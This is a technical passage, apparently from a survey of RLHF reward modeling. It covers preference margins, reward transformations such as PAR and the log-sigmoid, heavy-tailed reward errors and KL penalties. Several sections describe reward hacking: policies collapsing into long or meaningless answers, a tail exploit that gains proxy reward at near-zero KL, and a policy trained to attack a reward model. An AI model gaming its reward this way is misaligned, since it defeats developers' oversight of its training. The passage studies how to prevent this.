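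Disagreement between annotators stops the margin from growing indefinitely. If a fraction q of them prefer the first output, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.39 when q is 0.8. A dataset with one recorded choice per pair lacks this limit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that when the labels always favour the better output, a reward model with unbounded scores can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several annotations per comparison, and compares labels that keep the split with labels that record only the majority's choice. If three of four annotators prefer an output, labels that keep the split give a target margin of 1.10, while majority labels give no finite target.

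Early stopping also limits margins. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) stopped training their first reward model when its loss reached 0.3. If every pair had the same margin, a loss of 0.3 would correspond to a margin of 1.05 and a confidence of 74%, and a loss of 0.1 to a margin of 2.25 and a confidence of 90%.

Margins grow faster for some pairs than for others, even when the reward model is equally wrong about them. The model's last layer multiplies the network's internal representation h of an output by a vector of weights. As Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts*, the gradient for these weights has length σ(−m) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖, so two outputs with similar representations produce a weak update. A gradient step changes the margin m by the learning rate times σ(−m) times the square of the distance between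 the representations, so a pair ten times further apart gains margin a hundred times faster from this layer.

On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients of the four categories. Many of them pair a correct solution with a near copy that has one error. Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. This raised accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings. NormBT also gives more weight to near-identical pairs whose labels are little better than random, so it is best suited to carefully checked data.

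### Setting margins on purpose

The simplest way to train for a wider margin is to subtract a constant c from the margin m inside the loss, which becomes −log σ(m − c). With c = 1, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to m rises from 0.10 to 0.23 for a pair with a margin of 2.2. Meta set c for its Llama 2 reward models using annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen output was. Another approach is to multiply the whole loss by such a rating, which has the same effect as repeating the clearer preferences more often.

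Annotators often use rating scales inconsistently, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than that for C over D, the model's current margin between C and D becomes the value of c for A and B. Training treats that number as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its ranking of C and D.

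They tested these losses with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit score for an output is a constant times log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the same margins apply. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. The third column gives the correlation between the model's margins and the dataset's rating gaps, and the last gives the win rate against the model trained without a margin, as scored by a larger reward model.

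| Source of the margin | Accuracy | Correlation with rating gaps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 0.294 | – |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2% | 0.293 | 54.9% |
| Rating gap, subtracted | 71.9% | 0.343 | 61.3% |
| Rating gap, multiplying the loss | 72.1% | 0.338 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, each one used equally often | 80.0% | 0.245 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, paired at random | 71.1% | 0.364 | 62.4% |

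The most accurate method had the lowest correlation with the rating gaps, and the best outputs came from the method with the lowest accuracy. Using each preference equally often gives more weight to weak preferences, and the model learned to classify those at the expense of strong ones. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, the 80% accuracy rose slightly, so it probably came from the choice of pairs rather than from information about preference strength. With random pairing, uninformative labels lowered the win rate, so the original labels did help there. Labels from GPT-4.1 on a sample of 5,000 preferences gave a similar win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for subtracted rating gaps.

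A reward model can also supply its own margins. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for role-play, where expert labels are expensive. The reward model can still generate text, and c is the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. It ranked preferences 13% better than a plain Bradley–Terry model, but the full method also adds automatically labelled data, so the margin may explain only part of the gain. The approach is also somewhat circular, because the model sets wide margins on pairs where it already agrees with the label.

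Regression on ratings gives every margin a finite target. If annotators rate two outputs 4 and 3, the squared error is lowest at a gap of 1, and further training doesn't widen it. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing this error also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted preferences. The bound holds because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. If both scores are within 0.2 of their true values, the gap between them is off by at most 0.4, so the predicted win probability is off by at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. This assumes that σ of the true score gap gives the real preference rate.

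The scale of a regression model's final reward can still be arbitrary. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 base models to predict several ratings per output, such as correctness and verbosity, then searched for the weighted sum of these ratings that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. Doubling all the weights would double every margin without changing any ranking, so this search can't identify the right scale for training a policy.

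### Margins from best-of-N data

Many preference datasets come from best-of-N sampling. The best of a base model's N outputs is labeled as chosen, and either the worst or a random one of the others is labeled as rejected. Pukdee and colleagues derive the margins that Bradley–Terry training produces from such data.

Their cleanest result applies when the rejected output is an independent draw from the base model. The best reward model then scores each output by log(P_best(y)/P_base(y)), where P_best is the probability that y is the winner of N draws and P_base is the probability of a single draw. Let F(y) be the fraction of the base model's outputs that are no better than y. The margin between y and y′ is

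N · log(F(y)/F(y′)) + a term that stays bounded as N grows

The learned ranking is correct for every N, but the margins grow linearly with N. When each output is very improbable, the formula simplifies to (N − 1) · log(F(y)/F(y′)). The next table applies it to a pair of outputs, one better than 90% of the base model's outputs and the other better than 50%. The last column covers the case where the rejected output is the worst of N separate draws.

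| N | Margin, random rejected output | Confidence | Margin, worst rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% | 6.6 |
| 8 | 4.11 | 98% | 15.4 |
| 16 | 8.82 | 99.99% | 33.0 |

The two outputs are the same in every row, so the rise in confidence comes entirely from how the dataset was built. In real pipelines, both outputs come from the same set of candidates and the chosen one is always better, so unbounded scores have no finite optimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with bounded scores, the learned margins approach those of the independent version as N grows.

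A larger N makes each ranking easier to learn from few labels, but it also concentrates the data on the extremes, so the reward model trains on fewer comparisons between middling outputs. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, while larger values did better when pairs were scarce. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 dataset required generating half as much text. Unlike in the synthetic test, N = 2 never overtook the larger values on these prompts.

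The margin between two outputs also widens when the base model writes more outputs of intermediate quality. For safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved ranking accuracy the most, and adding high-scoring ones clearly reduced it. All these experiments measured only ranking accuracy, so the effect of wider margins on a policy remains untested.

### What happens to the policy's gradient

If reinforcement learning uses the reward model's raw scores, a more confident reward model gives the policy a larger gradient, because wider margins produce larger advantages. The factor σ(−m) shrinks the gradient as the margin m grows, but it applies to the reward model's own training, which is over by the time reinforcement learning starts.

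The next table uses the earlier three outputs. A has probability 0.5, and B and C, which have equal scores, together have the other 0.5. The gradient for A's logit is therefore 0.25 times the gap between A's reward and theirs. The last column shows the gradient if training first passes every score through a sigmoid.

| Score of A | Score of B and C | Confidence that A beats B | Gradient for A, raw scores | Gradient for A, after a sigmoid |
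|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.100 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 99% | 1.15 | 0.123 |
| 6 | 5 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 9.6 | 5 | 99% | 1.15 | 0.002 |

With raw scores, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% more than doubles the gradient. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise describes how the wide score gaps of Bradley–Terry models create a steep reward landscape that helps reinforcement learning. But if every margin grows by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the effect. With a KL penalty, doubling every margin has the same effect on the final policy as halving the penalty's coefficient λ. An overconfident reward model therefore pulls the policy further from its starting point, which is harmful when the scores are wrong.

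Applying a sigmoid to the scores can flatten the gradient, because the sigmoid saturates. A raw gap of 1 becomes σ(1) − σ(0) = 0.231 near zero, but only σ(6) − σ(5) = 0.004 between scores of 5 and 6. The reward model is equally confident about both pairs, since its confidence depends only on the raw gap, so the flattening comes from where the scores fall on the curve. That position is arbitrary, because a Bradley–Terry model has no fixed zero point. Subtracting 5.5 from both scores before applying the sigmoid would widen the second gap to 0.245.

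Normalization can't fully repair saturation. In a group with raw scores of 0, 5 and 6, the gap between the top two is a fifth of the gap between the bottom two. After a sigmoid, the fraction is less than a hundredth, and rescaling the whole group doesn't change it. The policy still learns to avoid the worst output but learns almost nothing about which of the two good ones is better. The next section explains why some developers accept this loss on purpose.

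### Confident on benchmarks, undecided on the policy's outputs

A reward model's confidence on benchmark pairs is a poor guide to its margins between the current policy's outputs, which are the ones that matter for training. Suppose it separates benchmark pairs by 5 points on average, but the typical margin between two of the policy's outputs is 0.1. The reward variance, which is half the average squared margin, is then only about 0.005. In the Pythia experiments, benchmark accuracy was likewise a poor guide to reward variance.

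The distance effect that Xie and colleagues found suggests one reason. A policy's outputs for the same prompt often share wording and structure, so their representations are close, and training the reward model on very different pairs does little to separate them. The remedy is to train it on the kinds of comparisons it will make during policy training. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for models that write reasoning for another model to carry out. It groups a reference piece of reasoning with deliberately damaged versions for the same problem, so the reward model learns to tell apart outputs that differ only in quality.

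### Ties from coarse judges

Some developers ask a language model to score outputs, which can produce exact ties. Suppose the model gives one output a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores, which weight each score by its probability, are 7.4 and 6.6.

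Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often this happens on RewardBench using scores from 1 to 9. In the table, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Judge | Pairs tied on the most likely mark | Tied pairs that the expected mark ranks correctly | Accuracy, most likely mark | Accuracy, expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
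| GPT-4o | 17% | 72% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 69% | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Breaking ties explains nearly all of the improvement. For GPT-4o, it accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. A finer scale was a less reliable way to reduce ties. With marks from 1 to 99, ties fell to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose to 20% for GPT-4o.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a mark made its marks more concentrated. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's mark for a single output fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Once the judge has written out one line of reasoning, the mark that follows is almost certain. Asking for reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with expected marks from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 88.0% to 87.4%. Smaller judges still needed written reasoning when they had to name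 the better of two outputs directly.

These tests used finished benchmark pairs. Two outputs from the same policy are probably harder to tell apart, so ties may be more common in training. The policy learns nothing from a group whose outputs all get the same mark, unless the mark is only one part of the reward, in which case the other part determines what it learns. *Correct Is Not Enough* combines a score for the quality of the reasoning with a check on whether another model succeeds in using it. The paper proves that when the quality score is constant, the outputs are ranked only by their chance of success, and group normalization then makes the reward nearly the same as one based on success alone.

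Judges that report a probability can also produce near-ties when their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by 0.0009. Converting them to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), gives 6.9 and 9.2, a gap of 2.3. This conversion recovers a usable difference if the judge's extreme probabilities are informative, but otherwise it amplifies noise.

### When confident reward models disagree

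Wide reward margins steepen the gradient whether or not they are correct. One way to check the margins is to retrain the reward model and see whether the scores change.

Banerjee and colleagues ran a low-compute version of this test with ten reward models based on Gemma-2B-it and about 50,000 preference pairs. They trained one model, froze its main network, added nine new scoring layers and trained all ten scoring layers on the same data. For the preferred outputs in four RewardBench categories, the median variance among the ten scores was above 3, a standard deviation of more than 1.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 1.7 to the score of one of two evenly matched outputs raises its chance of being preferred from 50% to 85%. The gaps between preferred and rejected outputs also varied substantially, so the models differed in more than their zero points.

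The disagreement measured with this setup could be too low, because fully separate reward models would have different main networks and might disagree more. It could also be too high, because the nine new layers trained for only half an epoch and some of the variation may be left over from their starting weights.

Benchmark averages can hide such differences. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained a reward model with five random seeds, its overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011, but its score for distinguishing subtly different outputs varied by 0.072. Training depends on these fine distinctions when the policy's outputs are all similar.

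Banerjee and colleagues use the disagreement to make training more cautious by multiplying each output's KL penalty by the variance of its reward estimate. For the same rise in probability, an output with a variance of 4 gets four times the penalty of one with a variance of 1, so the policy moves less towards outputs whose scores are uncertain. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with ordinary PPO, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy was 29% with ordinary PPO and 5% with the variance-weighted penalty.

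The variance penalty's effect on average reward is less clear. In this experiment, the mean ground truth reward was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But in an earlier version of the study, *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), the penalty lowered the mean from 0.34 to 0.22, barely above the starting policy's 0.19. The earlier policies each trained on one of the ten reward models, while the later ones trained on the average of all ten, and the prompts also differed. In both versions, results varied much less between training runs with the penalty, so it makes a bad result less likely, but it may also remove most of the improvement over the starting policy.

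## Clipping, squashing and stretching reward scores

A developer can also apply a function to the reward model's scores before using them to train the policy, without changing the reward model itself. Any strictly increasing function preserves the ranking of the outputs, but it can widen some margins and shrink others.

The next table compares five common choices. μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, r_min and r_max are the running extremes, and r_ref is the score of a reference output for the same prompt. The last four columns show the gap that remains between two outputs with the given raw scores, assuming μ = 0, r_ref = 0, s = 2, r_min = −8 and r_max = 8.

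| Function | Formula | −5 and −4 | 0 and 1 | 4 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Running standardization | (r − μ) / s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Log-sigmoid of centered reward | log σ(r − r_ref) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
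| Sigmoid of centered reward | σ(r − r_ref) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Clipping keeps small margins near the mean and erases margins beyond the limits. It fails when most of a prompt's outputs lie beyond the same limit, because those outputs then get the same score. If the limits are running, μ rises with the policy's scores and raises the upper limit, so the policy continues to be rewarded for ever higher scores.

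Min-max rescaling and running standardization are linear at any given moment, so they shrink small and large margins by the same factor, and neither reduces the incentive to chase implausibly high scores over ordinary improvements. They differ mainly in the divisor, which is the range for min-max rescaling and the standard deviation for standardization. Among 30,000 normally distributed scores, the range is about eight times the standard deviation, so min-max rescaling makes the reward about eight times smaller than standardization does, relative to a fixed KL penalty. Min-max rescaling is also sensitive to outliers. In the example, a single score of 72 would widen the range from 16 to 80 and shrink the margins between all other scores fivefold.

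The log-sigmoid is almost linear below the reference and almost flat above it, while the sigmoid is flat at both ends. When every output for a prompt scores far below the reference, the sigmoid therefore gives the policy almost no signal about which output is least bad. The log-sigmoid keeps that signal, but it has no lower limit, so one terrible output can produce a very large negative reward.

### The case for diminishing returns

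Both sigmoid methods give very good outputs nearly the same score. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid from the goal of producing good outputs, where an output is good if people would prefer it to the reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref).

The trained policy should then have the original policy's output distribution, conditioned on the output being good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each output's original probability by its probability of being good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability by e^(u/λ), where u is the reward used in training. With λ = 1, these two factors are equal when u = log σ(r − r_ref). A smaller λ strengthens the preference for good outputs, and a larger λ weakens it.

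Suppose one output beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so training on raw scores with λ = 1 multiplies the better output's probability relative to the other's by ten. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies it by only 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference between these two outputs, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

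Wang and colleagues tested this with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the KL penalty to compare policies at similar distances from the starting model. The log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores at every distance. It also left fewer outputs with very low or very high scores. Policies trained on raw scores had learned to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a professional, and both behaviors were much less common with the log-sigmoid.

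### Why the reference output matters

The Bradley–Terry model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so a sigmoid applied to them saturates at an arbitrary level. Subtracting the reference score first avoids this by giving each prompt a meaningful zero point.

Wang and colleagues found that centering the scores without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected for a constant shift, and that applying the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than using raw scores.

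The reference also sets the level at which the reward starts to flatten. If the reference is too low, the policy stops improving early, and if it is too high, every output lies on the linear part of the curve and the function has no effect. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a canned refusal.

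*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain sigmoid and calls the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model that generates the reference outputs, so its first outputs score about as well as the references and r − r_ref is near zero. The sigmoid is steepest there, with a slope of 0.25, so the reward responds most to improvement at the start of training. PAR averages the sigmoid over ten reference outputs by default, though a single one worked about as well.

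Training with centered versions of the sigmoid and similar curves consistently gave higher win rates than training with uncentered ones. Fu and colleagues also tried the shifted curve σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)). Its slope is below 0.0004 at the reference reward, where training starts, and rises to 0.75 three points above it. The policy learned slowly at first, then began reward hacking once its rewards had passed the steep part of the curve.

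### How PAR compared with the other functions

Fu and colleagues base PAR on the principles that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first, then level off. They tested these principles by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows results after one epoch. For AlpacaEval 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 judges each policy's answers against the supervised model's, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for longer answers. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10.

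| Reward used for training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (no reinforcement learning) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Running standardization | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid of centered reward | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
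| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policies trained on raw, clipped and standardized scores had collapsed by the end of the epoch. One raw-score policy answered a request for a slide presentation with a meaningless string of technical terms. In a longer run, the win rate fell during the second epoch with min-max rescaling but stayed high with PAR.

These differences are probably larger than they would be in a carefully tuned training run. All the methods used a KL coefficient of 0.005, but a function that shrinks the reward makes the KL penalty larger relative to it. This may be why min-max rescaling did so well and standardization so badly, although both are linear. Using the same coefficient may also have hurt the log-sigmoid, whose slope can reach 1, four times the sigmoid's maximum. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate test, reward hacking fell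 and the win rate rose. Capping the reward at a fixed value had a similar effect. The log-sigmoid experiments of 2024 are stronger evidence about the log-sigmoid because they compared policies at similar KL divergence.

The table also compares only the final checkpoints. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, so its main benefit is that stopping at the wrong time hurts performance less.

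Another reason to flatten high rewards is that the reward model becomes unreliable there. Its predicted chance that a response beats the reference tracked the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Above that, the PAR reward can rise by at most 0.2, while the raw reward keeps growing with the score.

### The role of the critic

PPO's second network, the *critic*, learns to predict rewards by minimizing squared error. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make this learning harder. The critic's errors pass into the advantages, which makes the policy's updates erratic. In their runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

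They also prove that, with rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. At their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is 1,000,000, which is too loose to explain anything. But apart from the KL penalty, PAR gives only one reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of each output, so the reward's variance can't exceed 0.25.

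If the critic is the weak point, PAR should help less with GRPO, which has no critic and already normalizes the reward's scale. Fu and colleagues' results on a dataset of helpfulness conversations mostly fit this prediction. They tried PPO, GRPO and A2C (advantage actor–critic, a simpler method that also trains a critic). With A2C, Gemma2-2B's win rate ended at 0.40 using raw scores and about 0.74 using PAR. With GRPO, the same model trained stably on both raw scores and PAR.

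With Llama-3.1-8B, A2C was stable on raw scores despite having a critic, and GRPO showed clear reward hacking even though it has no critic. GRPO's win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. PAR probably still helps GRPO because group normalization can't undo the sigmoid's saturation. Where reward hacking isn't a problem, PAR can lower the win rate. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO reached 0.84 with raw scores and 0.81 with PAR.

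### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model can score reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0 as t grows. Extreme values are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

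The proof constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Take all the outputs that score above a high threshold t, and raise their combined probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of them earns more than t, so together they raise the mean reward by at least about c. If F(t) was their original combined probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t) / F(t))

As the outputs get rarer, the logarithm grows but the factor c/t shrinks. With a heavy tail, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the KL divergence goes to zero. The next table uses c = 10, so the mean reward rises by about 10 or more in every case.

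| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy tail with F(t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence, light tail with F(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy that behaves normally 99.99% of the time can gain 10 points of proxy reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. If the ground truth reward is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can barely change it. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy gets no better. This part of the theory doesn't require the errors to be independent of the ground truth reward.

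If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded ground truth reward, the best policy's ground truth reward instead grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They suggest this is why other researchers have observed reward hacking even though the open reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

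Bounding the reward prevents the exploit. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in mean reward to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 could gain at most 0.035. The bound has to apply to each output's score, because squashing only the average reward leaves the exploit in place. The policy may then do best by keeping its KL divergence near zero, which also keeps its real improvement near zero.

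The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The best token sequence they found by searching directly for high scores was only about 1.9 points above average. It was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, while the average score would rise by about 0.02.

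Bounding rewards can also introduce an error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to an enormous one if both exceed the clipping limit.

### Replacing scores with percentiles

A percentile is another bounded reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) samples 100 outputs per prompt from the reference model and scores each new output by the fraction of them it beats, counting ties as half. This percentile depends only on ranking, so applying an increasing function to the raw scores doesn't change it.

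For outputs from the reference model, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives nearly every prompt the same starting reward variance of about 1/12. This would completely fix the compressed reward from the Pythia experiment, because that reward ranked outputs perfectly. But it would also spread out the scores on prompts where all the outputs are equally good and the reward model's small differences are noise. And once the policy's outputs beat all 100 reference outputs, their reward stays at 1 even if they improve further.

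Balashankar and colleagues then stretch the percentile u to suit how developers will use the model. If users will see the best of four outputs, the policy's weaker attempts matter little, and a reward of e^(10u) works well. It is 55 times steeper at the 90th percentile than at the median. If an attacker will make several attempts and keep the most harmful output, the worst one matters, and −e^(−10u) is steepest at the lowest percentiles. Compared with the best existing methods, these rewards improved best-of-four win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarization, and worst-of-four win rates by up to 5% for harmlessness.

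### Increasing the variance with GRPOVI

The bound on the gradient in terms of reward variance suggests stretching scores for another reason, which is to speed up training. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, do this with a method called GRPOVI. For each group of outputs, sorted from best to worst, it replaces the rewards r_i with new rewards z_i that maximize

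Σ p_i z_i²

where p_i is the output's probability under the reference model, rescaled so that the group's probabilities sum to 1. The new rewards must keep the same weighted mean, Σ p_i z_i = Σ p_i r_i. They must also keep the same order and stay between the original reward's limits, m and M. With the mean fixed, maximizing the average square is the same as maximizing the variance.

In the solution, some outputs at the top always get M, some at the bottom get m, and any left in between share a single value. Suppose four equally probable outputs have rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the limits are 0 and 1. The new rewards are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The mean is still 0.55, but the variance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2075. Once the outputs are sorted, finding the solution takes one pass through the group, so the extra computation is negligible.

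Yang and colleagues prove that this adjustment never lowers the starting policy's reward variance over all possible outputs and doesn't change its expected reward. This guarantee is limited because a group of eight outputs is a tiny fraction of everything the policy could write. The theorem linking variance to training time also assumes a fixed reward function, but an output's new reward depends on the rest of its group.

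GRPO's normalization cancels the increase in scale. In the example, the normalized advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 before the adjustment and 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21 after it. The group's spread is the same, but the gap between the top two outputs disappears and the gap between the second and third nearly doubles. Any speed-up must come mostly from these changes in relative margins.

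For real text, the probabilities of whole outputs often differ by many orders of magnitude, so the most probable output in a group usually has almost all the weight p_i. The constraint on the mean then keeps that output's reward near its old value. GRPOVI gives M to every output ranked above it and m to every output ranked below it, regardless of how much better or worse they are.

The experiments used two public reward models to fine-tune Pythia on UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. With both reward models, GRPOVI reached a clearly higher ground truth reward than GRPO after the same number of steps, averaged over four runs. Each run made only one pass through the prompts, at a low learning rate, so these results don't rule out more reward hacking later in training.

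### When stretching amplifies errors

Stretching helps when the reward model ranks outputs correctly but scores them too close together. If the ranking is uncertain, stretching turns small errors into large ones. Suppose two outputs' true scores differ by 0.1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each. It then ranks them in the wrong order 44% of the time. These mistakes usually produce modest gaps in the raw scores, but if GRPOVI gives one output M and the other m, every mistake has the largest possible effect.

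Stretching the extremes is even riskier, because reward hacking produces unusually high scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves every ranking. For example, an eighth power turns scores of 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 2 into about 0.004, 0.17, 1 and 256. After group normalization, the top output's advantage is 1.73 and the others all get about −0.58, which is about what a pass/fail reward would give if only the top output passed.

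Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on these rewards using GRPO with a KL penalty, and a stronger reward model measured the quality of its outputs. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, but quality rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL penalty with one based on *Rényi divergence* prevented the collapse. Rényi divergence gives much more weight than KL divergence to outputs whose probability has grown enormously. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 at a threshold of 1,000 to 16.1 at 100,000, so the penalty on the exploit grows with the threshold, while a KL penalty shrinks.

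Heavy tails can also appear without any stretching. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model with token sequences that didn't have to be readable text. With a KL penalty, the rewards the policy found became heavy-tailed, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary outputs, as in the 2024 tests, and still give extreme scores to outputs a policy finds during training.

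## Which reward errors slow learning, and when to give partial credit

Reward hacking usually starts with a bad output that scores higher than any good one. A wrong score that isn't the highest can also do harm if it draws probability away from the best output early in training. Other wrong scores make almost no difference, and a few speed up learning.

### How a mediocre output crowds out the best one

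In a policy with one logit per output, each logit's gradient is the output's probability times its advantage, so a common output with a modest advantage can have a larger gradient than a rare output with a large advantage.

Shang and colleagues demonstrate this with five outputs. The best has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1 each. In one of their settings, the policy starts with a probability of 0.05 on the best output, 0.5 on the mediocre one and 0.15 on each bad one. The next table shows one step with a learning rate of 1, first with the correct rewards and then with the mediocre output wrongly scored −1.

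| Output | Initial probability | Gradient, correct rewards | Probability after the step | Gradient, mediocre scored −1 | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.050 | +0.050 | 0.044 | +0.095 | 0.056 |
| Mediocre | 0.500 | +0.400 | 0.629 | −0.050 | 0.488 |
| Each bad output | 0.150 | −0.150 | 0.109 | −0.015 | 0.152 |

With the correct rewards, the best output's logit rises but its probability falls. An output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average logit (weighted by the policy's probabilities), which rises by 0.135 here. The wrong score removes competition from other outputs, so the best output gains probability from the first step.

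The early loss is slow to reverse. Once the bad outputs have disappeared, if the best output has probability p and the mediocre one has the rest, p grows at the rate 0.4p²(1 − p)². If one unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, the best output takes about 270 units to climb from 1% to 50%, and about 2,530 units to reach 50% from 0.1%.

Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would be a mistake here, since the variance is 0.82 with the correct rewards and only 0.19 with the wrong score. The problem arises later, when the policy has settled on the mediocre output. By then the variance under the correct rewards is tiny, and at p = 1% it is 0.0004.

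### How long the delay can last

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this attraction a "gravity well" and credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Jincheng Mei and colleagues. That paper showed that a policy concentrated on a suboptimal output is slow to leave it. Shang and colleagues prove that training can also drive the policy to concentrate on such an output.

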